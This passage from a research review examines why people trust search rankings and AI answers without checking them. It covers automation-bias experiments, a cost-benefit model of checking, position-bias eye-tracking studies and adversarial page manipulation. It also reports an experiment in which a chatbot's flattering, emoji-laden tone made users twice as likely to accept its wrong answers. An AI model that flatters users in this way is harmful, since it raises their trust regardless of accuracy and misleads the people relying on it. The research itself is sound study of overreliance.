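Participants caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of simple slips, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what counted as a company's emissions. They spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds).

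Many of the participants who accepted those harder errors had probably looked at the table and not known what was wrong, so closer monitoring would have helped them little. The results therefore combine people who did not check with people who checked and misjudged, and the timings do not separate the two groups.

#### Experts, and people who reject good advice

Other recent studies suggest that overreliance is far from universal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public on a task in which people made an identification, saw AI advice and could then change their answer. The rate of automation bias, meaning a switch to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. But unlike searchers,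 who usually see the ranking first, the participants had already committed to an answer, which gave them something to compare the advice with and perhaps to defend.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found less evidence of automation bias among experts doing tasks that matched their real work. Of seven such studies, three found much weaker evidence of it and four found none. Five of the studies that reported automation bias had used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in the task or special knowledge of it. Parasuraman and Manzey claim that experts are susceptible, but that leaves room for a smaller effect. Seven studies is a small number, and according to the survey, most of the studies reporting automation bias asked people to make predictions, which are difficult and may encourage anyone to rely on automation.

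Much of the evidence on experts comes from medicine. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review focused on clinical decision support systems. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026), the review recorded how often automation bias occurs, what influences it and what reduces it, and showed that relying too much on automated advice can lead people to adopt wrong judgments. Bengio and colleagues cite a newer study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI support. If that reflects a loss of skill, a clinician could check as carefully as before and still find fewer tumours.

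### Which links have experiments established?

The idea that trust hides failures depends on three claims: a system's competence builds trust, trust reduces checking, and reduced checking lets failures through. Each claim has a different kind of evidence.

| Link | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competence raises trust | Reported trust rose with reliability (Bailey and Scerbo) | Experimental |
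| Trust reduces checking | People who favoured AI missed more errors (Beck and colleagues) | Correlational, and checking only inferred |
| Less checking means more missed failures | Controllers who missed a conflict had looked at the radar less (*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*) | Correlational, from gaze |
| Steady or high reliability leads to missed failures, by whatever route | Constant reliability reduced detection (Parasuraman and colleagues), as did higher reliability (Bailey and Scerbo) | Experimental |

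The second link is the weakest. Bailey and Scerbo found that trust rose and monitoring declined as reliability increased, as the chain predicts. But reliability could have caused each change separately, by making people like the system and by giving them less to notice. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, a dissertation that appears to cover the same two studies, Bailey (2004) adds that people who reported more trust monitored worse. But if the people with the most reliable system reported the most trust, reliability could account for that correlation too.

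The experiments in the table varied the system's reliability or measured attitudes people already had. A cleaner test would keep the system the same and change only what people believed about it. Researchers could give two groups the same faulty ranker, describe it to one group as thoroughly tested and to the other as a prototype, and record which results each group opened.

People who never look at a gauge cannot see it move, so the third link holds for them. It fails when people look without taking in the reading, or when they take it in but lack the knowledge to interpret it, as with the emissions rules. Looking more often would not necessarily help either group.

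### From the cockpit to the results page

People search in order to do something else, such as write an email or treat a headache, and that task competes for their attention. A competing task was also the most important factor in the flight simulator. Searchers also see far more good results than manipulated ones. The complacency experiments give good reason to expect people to monitor results poorly under these conditions, whether or not trust is the cause.

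These findings fit the Glasgow workshops less well. Participants' whole task there was to examine the results, so the closest parallel is the condition in which Parasuraman and colleagues found very efficient detection. The complacency they measured also took about 20 minutes of steady automation to appear, while the Glasgow participants had seen monoT5 rank results for only one query before the Tylenol list. Beck and colleagues' null result is another reason to doubt that a short run of success was enough on its own. However, the workshops let people compare monoT5 with a much worse ranker and discuss the difference at length, which may have made a stronger impression than three correct emissions figures.

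The difference may lie in whether people knew what to look for. Participants in the simulators had practised the task and knew what a failure looked like, such as a gauge in its red zone. Nobody had told the Glasgow participants that a manipulated snippet might repeat a brand name. Undivided attention helps a great deal when people know what to look for, but probably much less when they don't. The emissions task suggests the same. Checking was the only job there too, and people still missed most of the errors they could catch only by understanding the rules.

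Unlike a cockpit alarm, a language model can explain its advice in good prose. Okumura argues that such explanations make the advice seem more credible, and that people who can't verify claims in a field have little to test the explanations against.

That last problem also affects ranked lists. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, and the participants in the emissions experiment had the company's own table in front of them. A searcher who doubts a result has to find another source, which takes longer than glancing at a gauge, and that source may also be wrong. The experiments on attention also concern failures that people could have seen by looking, so they are a poor guide to how people cope when the ranker has put the page they need far down the list.

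## Is it reasonable to stop checking a system that has been right so far?

It is reasonable up to a point, because a person who opened sources to verify every search result would get little else done. The value of a check depends on how likely a mistake is, how likely the check is to find it, and how much harm the mistake would do. A good record is evidence only about the first of these, and only for mistakes the person would have noticed.

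### When a check pays for itself

On average, a check pays when

$$p \cdot d \cdot L > c$$

- $p$ is the probability that the output is wrong.
- $d$ is the chance that a check finds the error, if there is one.
- $L$ is the loss that the error would cause if the person acted on it.
- $c$ is the cost of the check, including the person's time.

Suppose someone regularly asks a search assistant which spare parts fit which household appliances. Ordering the wrong part wastes £20. Opening the source takes a minute, which they value at £0.20, and reveals half of wrong answers. If the chance of an error is $p$, a check saves $p$ × 0.5 × £20 on average, so it is worth it only if $p$ is above 1 in 50.

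Estimating that chance from experience requires a starting assumption. A common one is a uniform prior, which means that before the first check the person treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The calculation also assumes that each answer has the same chance of being wrong and that a clean check means the answer was right. After $n$ clean checks, the probability that the next answer is wrong is the average of all possible error rates $r$, weighted by how well each one explains the record:

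$$\frac{\int_0^1 r(1-r)^n\,dr}{\int_0^1 (1-r)^n\,dr}=\frac{1}{n+2}$$

This is a case of Laplace's rule of succession. In the spare-parts example, it gives these values:

| Clean checks so far | Chance that the next answer is wrong | Average saving from checking it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | £5.00 |
| 8 | 1 in 10 | £1.00 |
| 48 | 1 in 50 | 20p |
| 49 | 1 in 51 | 19.6p |
| 98 | 1 in 100 | 10p |

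After 48 clean checks, the saving exactly equals the cost. After 49, checking no longer pays.

The stopping point depends heavily on the stakes and less on the prior. A uniform prior is pessimistic, since it gives a new system an even chance of being wrong. Someone who starts by expecting one error in ten (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9) would estimate the chance of an error after $n$ clean checks at 1/($n$ + 10) and stop after 41. If a wrong answer would cost £2,000, someone with the uniform prior would find checking worthwhile until they had 4,999 clean checks.

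The model also leaves out the value of the information a check provides. A person who stops checking altogether learns nothing more about the system, so they would not find out if an update made it worse. That is a reason to keep making occasional spot checks after the 49th.

### Do people weigh effort against risk?

Few people would do this calculation before opening a link, but their behaviour can shift in the direction it predicts. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies in which 731 people in total looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They wanted to understand why people in earlier experiments had accepted wrong AI advice just as often when it came with an explanation.

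They suggest that those explanations had saved people no effort, because checking an AI's written reasons for an answer about a passage takes about as much work as reading the passage. In the maze studies, explanations did not affect overreliance when the task was easy, but reduced it when the task was harder and following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance more. In a study of 114 people, higher pay for a correct answer also reduced it.

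Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice, not an inevitable feature of human thinking. In the model, a clearer explanation reduces the effort of checking, and higher pay raises the loss from a mistake. But people who check more when checking is easier or mistakes matter more may still check far too little. For searchers, the finding suggests that a link beside an AI answer helps only if it makes checking easier, as a link to the relevant sentence does. A link to a 60-page report may leave the reader with nearly as much work as before.

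Bonuses for accuracy don't always help, and the one in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment did not. Only the most accurate 10% could win it, so participants may have doubted that a little extra care would be enough. A larger reward also gives people little reason to check for errors they cannot recognise.

Incentives may also explain some of the disagreement about experts. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, nine studies found automation bias and four did not, though these counts are approximate because the survey's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. The bias was weaker or absent among experts doing their usual work, but expertise alone apparently did not prevent it. Two of the studies that found it tested people with relevant training, such as medical students, on tasks outside their usual work, such as labelling medical articles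 by topic.

The survey's explanation is that many participants, such as crowd workers trying to finish many tasks quickly, had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. This is an inference from comparing studies that also differed in other ways. Evidence on real users is also limited, since only 12 of the survey's 41 papers tested a system on the experts it was meant for.

A person searching for advice about their own headache cares more about the answer than a crowd worker would, which gives them a reason to check it. But they are worse than a doctor at recognising bad advice.

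### The dispute over complacency

If skipping a check can be sensible, missing an error does not prove that someone was careless. Moray and Inagaki raised this objection to research on complacency in 2000. An operator with several instruments cannot watch them all at once, so even one who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. Moray and Inagaki therefore argued that researchers can call someone complacent only if they show that the person looked less often than optimal monitoring requires. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their further point that calling an operator complacent blames them for what may be bad system design.

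By this standard, if 49 checks had found no errors, the person looking up spare parts would not be complacent to skip the next one, even if that answer turned out to be wrong, because they took a reasonable risk.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to work out such a standard for a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention to measure how efficiently people monitored. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but they improved over time, which the researchers considered inconsistent with complacency. If growing trust had caused the poor monitoring, the monitoring should have got worse, as it did in Bailey and Scerbo's experiments.

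The right standard is debatable. The best monitoring strategy in the flight model did not depend on how reliable the automation was, whereas in the spare-parts example a more reliable system should be checked less often. The same behaviour could therefore count as complacent under one model and sensible under the other.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticised the concept of complacency more broadly. They called it a folk model, roughly an everyday notion that researchers treat as a scientific explanation. They argued that the term replaces one label with another instead of breaking behaviour down into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could prove it wrong, and that people easily extend it to situations it was never meant to cover.

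Reasoning about complacency could become circular. Someone might say that the Glasgow participants accepted the comedian among the Tylenol results because they were complacent, and then cite that acceptance as evidence of complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to what people do. For search, that could mean recording which results people open and how long they read them.

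Accident investigators also use the word "complacency" broadly. Aerossurance discusses a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch on accidents and near misses involving track workers. Investigators assigned "complacency and over familiarity" to 75% of incidents going back to 2005, more than any other factor. In one near miss near Doncaster in 2015, the workers had already walked along the line while trains were running, and nothing had happened. After lunch they did it again, without arranging for the line to be blocked. They all agreed afterwards that complacency had played a part.

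More precisely, in terms of the cost-benefit model, their mistake was treating one safe walk as good evidence about a risk that could have killed them. One success could not justify skipping the precaution when the possible loss was that large, which is clear without calculating an exact optimum. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose paper the rail investigators drew on, recommends asking whether a person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. This distinction is also useful for search, because someone who has never heard that people manipulate rankings might check more after learning about it, while someone who already knows and accepts the risk probably would not.

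In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel by defending the concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's understanding of what is going on around them). They argued that a large body of experiments supports all three concepts, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physical signs and questionnaires. They added that the concepts are distinct from performance and that claims about them can be proved false.

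A researcher can measure people's trust before a test and use it to predict who will miss a failure, and that prediction can be wrong. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity for trust, but a weaker one for complacency, because a person can trust a system and still watch it closely. The study of air traffic controllers' eye movements is more useful for complacency, since it measured how often they looked separately from whether they missed a conflict. But it could not establish how often they should have looked, so Moray and Inagaki's objection still applies.

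In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) still make their wider complaint that the field habitually views humans as components of work systems.

### What an adversary changes

The estimate of 1/($n$ + 2) depends on the next answer being like the previous ones. This assumption is fairly reasonable for accidental errors if the ranker and the type of question stay the same, but it is poor when someone is trying to deceive the user.

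Forty-nine good answers about spare parts are evidence that the ranker usually handles such questions well. But if nobody tried to manipulate those answers, they are almost no evidence of how well it would handle a page that a seller has rewritten to fool it.

An attacker can also choose which query to target. Suppose a seller has pushed a misleading page to the top for one model of washing machine, and the assistant's answer about that model is almost certainly wrong. A check that works half the time would save the searcher about £10 on average. Judging by the assistant's past accuracy, the searcher would estimate the saving at 19.6p and skip the check. The ranker's average accuracy could still be excellent, because the attack affects only one query.

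Attackers have most reason to target queries where a wrong answer is expensive and hard to spot. If a wrong answer would lose the user £2,000, and a check costs 20p and catches only one manipulation in ten, checking is worthwhile when the chance of manipulation is above 1 in 1,000. Attackers can also choose when to act, for instance by keeping a page accurate until it ranks well and then changing it.

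#### Missed errors look like successes

The example so far has an inconsistency. It treats every clean check as proof that the answer was right, even though the check misses half of all errors. At an error rate of $r$, the chance of a clean check is actually $1-dr$, not $1-r$. Using this in the same calculation gives, after more than a few checks, an estimate of about

$$\frac{1}{d\,(n+2)}$$

When $d$ is 0.5, the chance of an error after 49 clean checks is about 1 in 25, twice the earlier figure. Checking remains worthwhile until about 98 clean checks. Someone who counts every clean check as a correct answer therefore stops after about half that many, even when all the errors are accidental.

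A person could correct for this if they knew how many errors their checks missed. They usually don't know this when answers are manipulated, and the attacker is trying to make the number as high as possible. Suppose one answer in ten is manipulated so well that this person's checks would never reveal it, and the others are all correct. About five of their 49 clean checks would have been of manipulated answers, and each would have increased their confidence. They would estimate the error rate at 1 in 51 when it was 1 in 10.

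More diligence would not help this person. If $d$ is zero, a check has no benefit, so under the model it is right not to check, however common manipulation is. The person can therefore behave reasonably and still be deceived every time.

The evidence gets even worse once someone stops checking, because they then learn about the error rate only from answers whose consequences later come to light. They can easily remember searches that caused no obvious trouble as correct answers.

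#### Unpredictable checks

A fixed stopping rule also gives an attacker something to exploit. If people always stop after 49 clean checks, an attacker who can wait has nothing to fear from the next search. Checking at random removes that advantage. Suppose a person checks a share $s$ of answers, chosen unpredictably. An attacker who gains $G$ from a successful manipulation and loses $F$ when caught will, on average, lose out if

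$$s > \frac{G}{d\,(G+F)}$$

If the attacker stands to gain £10 or lose £90, and checks catch manipulation half the time, checking just over one answer in five is enough to make the attack unprofitable. A well-known publisher might have that much to lose. An anonymous spammer who can set up another site tomorrow loses almost nothing, so $F$ is close to zero. The formula then gives a checking rate of nearly 200%, which means no single user can deter that attacker even by checking every answer.

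If manipulation affects only one search in a million and the stakes are ordinary, checking every result would take far more effort than it was worth. But searchers can't learn how common manipulation is from their own past results, even if those all seemed fine. They need other evidence, such as the results of deliberate attempts to attack the ranker.

### Why a visible mistake costs trust and a hidden one doesn't

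People sometimes abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and judge it more harshly than they would a human adviser. Dietvorst and colleagues named this pattern "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Other researchers have found "algorithm appreciation", in which people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. According to *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), reliance varies with whether a task seems objective or subjective, whether people can override the algorithm, and whether its description makes it sound like a novice or an expert.

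Much of the earlier evidence came from simple tools, so Anthis and colleagues tested a generative one. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was $0.27 among people who had seen one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

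The reaction was in the right direction but fairly small. If people had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and had cared only about their average winnings, they would have bid about $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. A fivefold increase in errors reduced the actual bids by less than a quarter. (Participants had to write their own prompts, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own ability.)

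More importantly, the participants could easily find the errors because they saw both what the tool was supposed to draw and what it drew, and afterwards received a summary of the results. The experiment shows how people respond to errors they know about, but someone reading manipulated search results gets no such summary.

Suppose the person in the spare-parts example has made 49 clean checks and makes one more as a spot check, and this time the answer is wrong. If they notice, Laplace's rule raises their estimate of the error rate from 1 in 51 to 2 in 52, or about 1 in 26. A further check would now save about 38p, so it becomes worth making again. If they miss the error, they count it as a 50th success and their estimate falls to 1 in 52, which makes them slightly less careful than before.

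Aversion therefore depends on how obvious a ranker's mistakes are rather than how many it makes. The Glasgow participants lost confidence in BM25 as soon as they saw its results for "famous doctor". People have less reason to distrust a neural ranker that returns fewer ridiculous results, even if it is easier to manipulate. Those who do notice a manipulated result may mistake it for an ordinary error. They might then trust the ranker a little less on every query, including the many that nobody has manipulated, without becoming any more suspicious of the page that exploited it.

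## Why do people accept a ranking or an AI answer without checking it?

People mostly rely on quick cues, such as a result's position, how well an answer reads, and whether it comes with references, rather than working out whether each check is worth the effort. These cues are often useful, since a good search engine puts better pages first. But manipulators can imitate them, and some raise trust even when they have nothing to do with accuracy. Still, some people check every answer they get, and telling people that AI wrote a text seems, if anything, to lower their trust in it.

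### Trust in position

Searchers click the first result far more than any other. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* cites figures from 2014 in which the first result received 31% of all clicks and the top five received more than two-thirds. This doesn't prove that people trust the ranking, because the first result is often the best one. To test whether they do, researchers have to change the order of the results without telling the searchers.

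Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, changed the order of Google's results for some students at Cornell University and tracked the students' eye movements. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, had already published detailed figures from what appears to be the same experiment. Twenty-two students used Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. Software between the students and Google left the results alone for one group, swapped the top two for another, and reversed the whole page for the rest. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected anything.

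Outside judges separately ranked the snippets by how promising they looked. The table covers the cases in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results, and it combines the normal and swapped groups.

| Judges' opinion | Clicked the first result | Clicked the second result |
|---|---|---|
| First looks better | 34 | 2 |
| Both look equally good | 20 | 4 |
| Second looks better | 15 | 9 |

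The snippet the judges preferred got 34 of 36 clicks when it came first, but only 9 of 24 when it came second, which suggests that position affected students' choices. Some students may have disagreed with the judges, who agreed with one another in only 82.5% of cases. But that would not explain why the first result also got 20 of 24 clicks when the judges saw no difference between the snippets.

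People may accept a ranking because they trust it or because they want to save effort. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) distinguishes between people who click high-ranked results to avoid weighing up a long list and people who take a high rank as a sign of expertise. Some of the Cornell data fit the effort explanation. In an earlier phase with unaltered results, students who clicked the first link had looked at the second one beforehand only 57% of the time. In the other cases, they can't have preferred the first snippet to the second, which they hadn't read. But they may have trusted Google enough to think that reading it was unnecessary, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

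#### When the results got worse

The students with reversed results noticed a difference in quality but did not suspect manipulation. They looked at more snippets and clicked further down the page, at position 4.03 on average compared with 2.66 in the normal group. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80. But Pan and colleagues report that this extra scrutiny did not raise their success rate to that of the normal group.

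The good results were still on the page, but students in the reversed group may have missed them partly because the screen typically showed only the first five or six results without scrolling, and the reversal had moved Google's best results to the bottom. These students also made worse choices near the top. Among clicks on the first five positions, the average result ranked 3.27 in the judges' order of relevance, compared with 2.67 for the other two groups. Joachims and colleagues think people judge a result partly by comparing it with its neighbours, so a mediocre page looks better among poor ones. These are rough estimates, since only five students in the reversed group had usable eye-tracking data.

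Reversing a page of results also gives searchers a much stronger warning than most manipulation would. If someone moves one bad result to the top and leaves the other nine alone, the list still looks good, and searchers have less reason to examine it closely.

#### Ten years later

Schultheiß and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany. As in the original experiment, reversing the order of the results made people examine them more closely. They spent 37.6 seconds on each results page, compared with 16.5 seconds when the order was normal, and their eyes stopped on it about two and a half times as often.

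In the German study, about half of the first clicks on reversed pages went to the bottom result, which was Google's original first choice. Relevance influenced clicks much more than position did, although position had more influence on where people looked. At Cornell, by contrast, the top link still received the most clicks even when the researchers changed the order, Joachims told The Cornell Daily Sun (*cornell u study reveals students trust in google*, 2007).

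Position still affected what people clicked. Google's first result received about 80% of first clicks in its normal place, but only about 55% when the researchers moved it to second. Results that nobody clicked at the bottom of the normal page each got up to 10% of clicks when the researchers moved them to the top half.

The title of the German paper suggests that trust in Google fell over those ten years, but the two studies differed in other ways. Most of the German students were studying library and information management or a similar subject, and Schultheiß and colleagues think their courses on web searching may have helped them. The German study also asked participants, rather than outside judges, to rate the relevance of the snippets after each task, which the researchers consider an improvement. But someone who has just clicked a result and found the answer there has good reason to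 rate it highly, which would make relevance seem more important than it was. Using outside judges has the opposite problem, because any disagreement between judge and participant can look like blind trust in the ranking.

How much people rely on the ranking also depends on the type of question. Half the tasks in both studies asked for a particular website, which a searcher can often recognise from the result itself. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (2007) reports that when people needed a fact, they tried the top results even when these seemed less relevant, probably because they trusted the search engine's ranking. A manipulated page should therefore benefit most from its position on questions that searchers can't answer from the snippets.

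### Why good writing seems true

Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in information. In 1999, Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge the easily readable statements true, although colour was irrelevant to their truth. Alter and Oppenheimer reviewed this research in 2009 and found similar effects for many kinds of ease. People also tend to judge a statement truer if its words are easy to pronounce or if something they have just seen has brought the same idea to mind.

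That last effect could apply to ranked lists. In the Glasgow workshops, the other Tylenol results may have made the brand name in the comedian's snippet feel familiar and right. This is speculation, because the workshops did not measure fluency. But a participant became suspicious because the snippet read strangely, and a better-written snippet might not have raised that suspicion.

#### When ease stops being evidence

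Treating good writing as a sign of accuracy is reasonable if accurate texts are more likely to be well written. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\frac{P(A \mid F)}{P(\text{not } A \mid F)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}\times\frac{P(F \mid A)}{P(F \mid \text{not } A)}$$

Here $A$ means that a text is accurate, and $F$ means that it reads well. The last fraction measures how much the writing reveals about accuracy.

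Suppose half of the texts on some subject are accurate, and 80% of the accurate ones and 40% of the inaccurate ones read well. Accurate texts are then twice as likely to read well, so a well-written text has a two in three chance of being accurate. Now suppose a language model writes all of the texts, half are still accurate, and 98% read well whether they are accurate or not. A well-written text then has only a one in two chance of being accurate, the same as any other text. A reader who still relies on good writing as a sign of accuracy will put the chance at two in three.

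Good prose used to take time and skill, and a writer who took care over the sentences had often taken some care over the facts. It was never proof of accuracy, since advertisers could always pay for it. Language models now let honest writers and manipulators alike produce it with much less time and skill.

#### Longer and friendlier answers

People generally overestimate how accurate language models' answers are, according to UC Irvine's (2025) summary of research by its cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and others. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), part of that research, found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate.

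People may respond this way because they treat length as a sign of knowledge, as they might with a person who can talk about a subject in detail. Fluency doesn't easily explain the result, because a longer text takes more effort to read. Length is an unreliable sign for the same reason good prose is, since a language model can write three more paragraphs about a wrong answer as easily as about a right one.

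A conversational format also seems to make people trust information more. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an experiment in which people found information more credible, and were worse at spotting inaccuracies in it, when it came in a conversation rather than as static text. It also cites interviews in which people considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". Those are sensible minimum requirements, but a plausible wrong answer also meets them.

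Inconsistencies in an answer can also alert readers to a problem. Liao, Lombrozo and Russakovsky, with other researchers, asked people to think aloud while they used a language model to answer factual questions. Explanations, inconsistencies within them, and sources were among the features that affected how far people relied on the model's answers. A reader can notice an inconsistency without knowing anything about the subject, but a consistent answer lacks this warning sign even if it is wrong.

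### References, labels and ratings

Experiments on rankings and chatbots usually vary several things at once, because a different system also gives different answers. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) avoided this by showing different groups the same text with different labels and features. The text came from nine of Google's AI summaries on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, which they showed to 4,927 Americans in March and April 2024. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and said how willing they were to share it with a friend. Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a single trust score.

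| Change to the presentation | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting the answer as ordinary search instead of AI | +0.04 (uncertain) | +0.14 |
| Adding references | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Replacing a valid reference with an invalid one | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Highlighting uncertain passages | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Saying that few users found it helpful, not many | −0.21 | −0.29 |
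| Explaining how AI search works | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

All these effects are small on a seven-point scale. People's opinion of an answer evidently depended far more on other things, including the subject.

#### References that nobody needs to open

Adding references to answers raised people's trust in them. Replacing one of the links in an answer with a link that was broken or led to an irrelevant page made no detectable difference to that trust.

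A reader usually can't tell that a link is broken without clicking it, so people who didn't click saw two nearly identical versions and had little to react to. Most of the other references were also fine. The result mainly indicates that people gave credit for references they had not checked, and that those who did check were too few or too forgiving to change the average.

The answer about inflation is a clearer example because the error was in the text. Google's summary confused inflation with deflation and recommended more government spending and lower taxes, which tend to push prices up. One of its sources was an article about how governments fight deflation. Li and Aral had not planned this mistake but left it in. References significantly raised people's trust in the answer. A reader who knew some economics could have caught the error without opening the source, but others would have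 needed to read it carefully.

#### The AI label

Li and Aral also found weak evidence that people trusted the same text less when it had an AI label, which goes against the idea that people simply defer to AI. The difference in trust was 0.04 points, and when the researchers repeatedly reshuffled the group assignments at random, 27% of the reshuffles produced a difference at least that large. People were also somewhat less willing to share a text if they believed that AI had written it. This effect was about three times as large and held up in the same test.

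The comparison group saw the text laid out like an ordinary Google excerpt, with a statement that AI had not created it, so the design may have contributed to the difference. Either way, the finding is as relevant to manipulation as the one about references. Labelling a page as AI may make people slightly more cautious, and does not automatically make them less so.

The average also combines groups that trusted the AI answers to different degrees. Trust was higher among people with college degrees, people who had worked in technology, and frequent users of AI. The average may have changed, because about a third of the participants had never used AI search and regular use has become much more common since 2024.

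#### Marking uncertainty

Some participants saw coloured highlighting based on a Google feature. Green marked statements where Google had found similar content online, and orange marked statements where it had found conflicting content or none. One version used both colours, and another used only orange.

Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low. Their experiment can't fully support this, because nobody saw an answer with only green highlighting. Orange also seems to have caused nearly all of the effect. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours, and across the two versions, highlighting lowered it by 0.16 points. If each version appeared about half the time, trust was about the same with both colours as with no highlighting.

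Lower trust may have been justified here, since the researchers had used orange to highlight claims that other web pages contradicted. But people who saw the highlighting spent about five seconds less on each answer than people who saw plain AI answers. Perhaps they already knew from the highlighting which parts to doubt and saw no need to investigate further.

#### Random ratings

The "users who found this helpful" percentages were random numbers. Some participants saw a figure between 65% and 95%, others one between 5% and 35%. The difference moved trust by more than twice as much as adding references did. A manipulator who can fake ratings may therefore gain more from them than from inventing a source, and readers have no link to click that would expose the deception. (The comparison is between high and low ratings, though, and adding ratings of either kind had almost no effect on average.)

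#### Do people who trust an answer spend less time on it?

Li and Aral provide weak evidence that trust reduces scrutiny, an effect the experiments on automation could not isolate. They report that people who trusted an answer more spent less time on it and clicked more, but the difference in time was small. Each extra point of trust went with 1.1 seconds less on a page where people spent about 52 seconds on average. Even the difference between the lowest and highest possible trust scores would amount to seven seconds. Trust explained about a thousandth of the variation in time.

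The researchers also did not vary trust to see how it affected reading time. People who read for longer may find more to object to, and people in a hurry may rate every answer generously. The measured time also included filling in the questionnaire.

The clicks are even harder to interpret. People averaged between eight and nine clicks per page, but they needed at least six of those to rate the answer. Adding references produced about one extra click for every three answers. The AI and ordinary search groups differed by more than that, even though neither group had any links to click.

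### Who checks, and does it help?

Yazan and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which people could use any source they liked. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that could search the web. The chatbot's answer to each question was already on the screen, with links to its sources, and three of the six answers were wrong. For example, one question asked which individual man-eating animal had killed the most people, and the chatbot answered the malaria mosquito instead of a tigress that lived in Nepal and India. People could click a button to open a Google search for the question, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

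How much people checked varied far more from person to person than from question to question. Eighty-two people opened at least one ordinary web page for every question, 63 never opened any, and only 54 did so for some questions and not others. Some people consulted AI sources instead, which these figures leave out. In total, 13% used nothing beyond the answer on the screen.

People were not detectably more likely to check the chatbot's answers when they were wrong, apparently because the wrong answers did not look suspicious enough. Beck and colleagues' participants likewise spent about as long on wrong emissions figures as on correct ones. The chatbot's users did open more web pages when they thought a question would be hard for a chatbot, but their sense of difficulty was not very reliable. It helped them reject wrong answers but also made them reject right ones, and overall it slightly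 lowered their accuracy.

#### Trust works in both directions

People who trusted chatbots were much less likely to open web pages and more likely to ask the same chatbot follow-up questions. Follow-up questions can clear up a misunderstanding, but they don't test an answer well, because the chatbot may repeat its error or rely on the same bad source.

Yazan and colleagues analysed the right and wrong answers separately. They compared people whose trust differed by one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average.

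- When the chatbot was right, greater trust multiplied the odds of choosing the correct answer by about 1.7.
- When the chatbot was wrong, greater trust multiplied those odds by about 0.7.

Over all six questions, the two effects cancelled out, and trust had no detectable effect on accuracy. That result depends on the researchers having arranged for the chatbot to be wrong half the time. If the chatbot were usually right, people who trusted it would probably do better overall but would still be more likely to accept its few wrong answers.

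Yazan and colleagues asked about trust after the task and treat the answers as a measure of people's general attitude to chatbots, but the task could easily have affected those answers. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in three errors would have good reason to report less trust, so catching errors could have lowered trust, rather than low trust leading people to catch errors.

#### A friendly tone

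Half of the participants used a warm chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and included emojis. When it was wrong, their odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high as with the neutral chatbot. The researchers had rewritten the same answers in both styles, so the friendliness did not indicate whether an answer was correct. Only seven people mentioned the tone when asked how they had decided what to trust, and four of those counted it against the chatbot.

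Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth had a significant effect only on wrong answers. But its estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Warmth may make people more inclined to agree with an answer, whether it is right or wrong. It did not significantly change how often they checked or how many questions they got right.

#### Why checking did not help much

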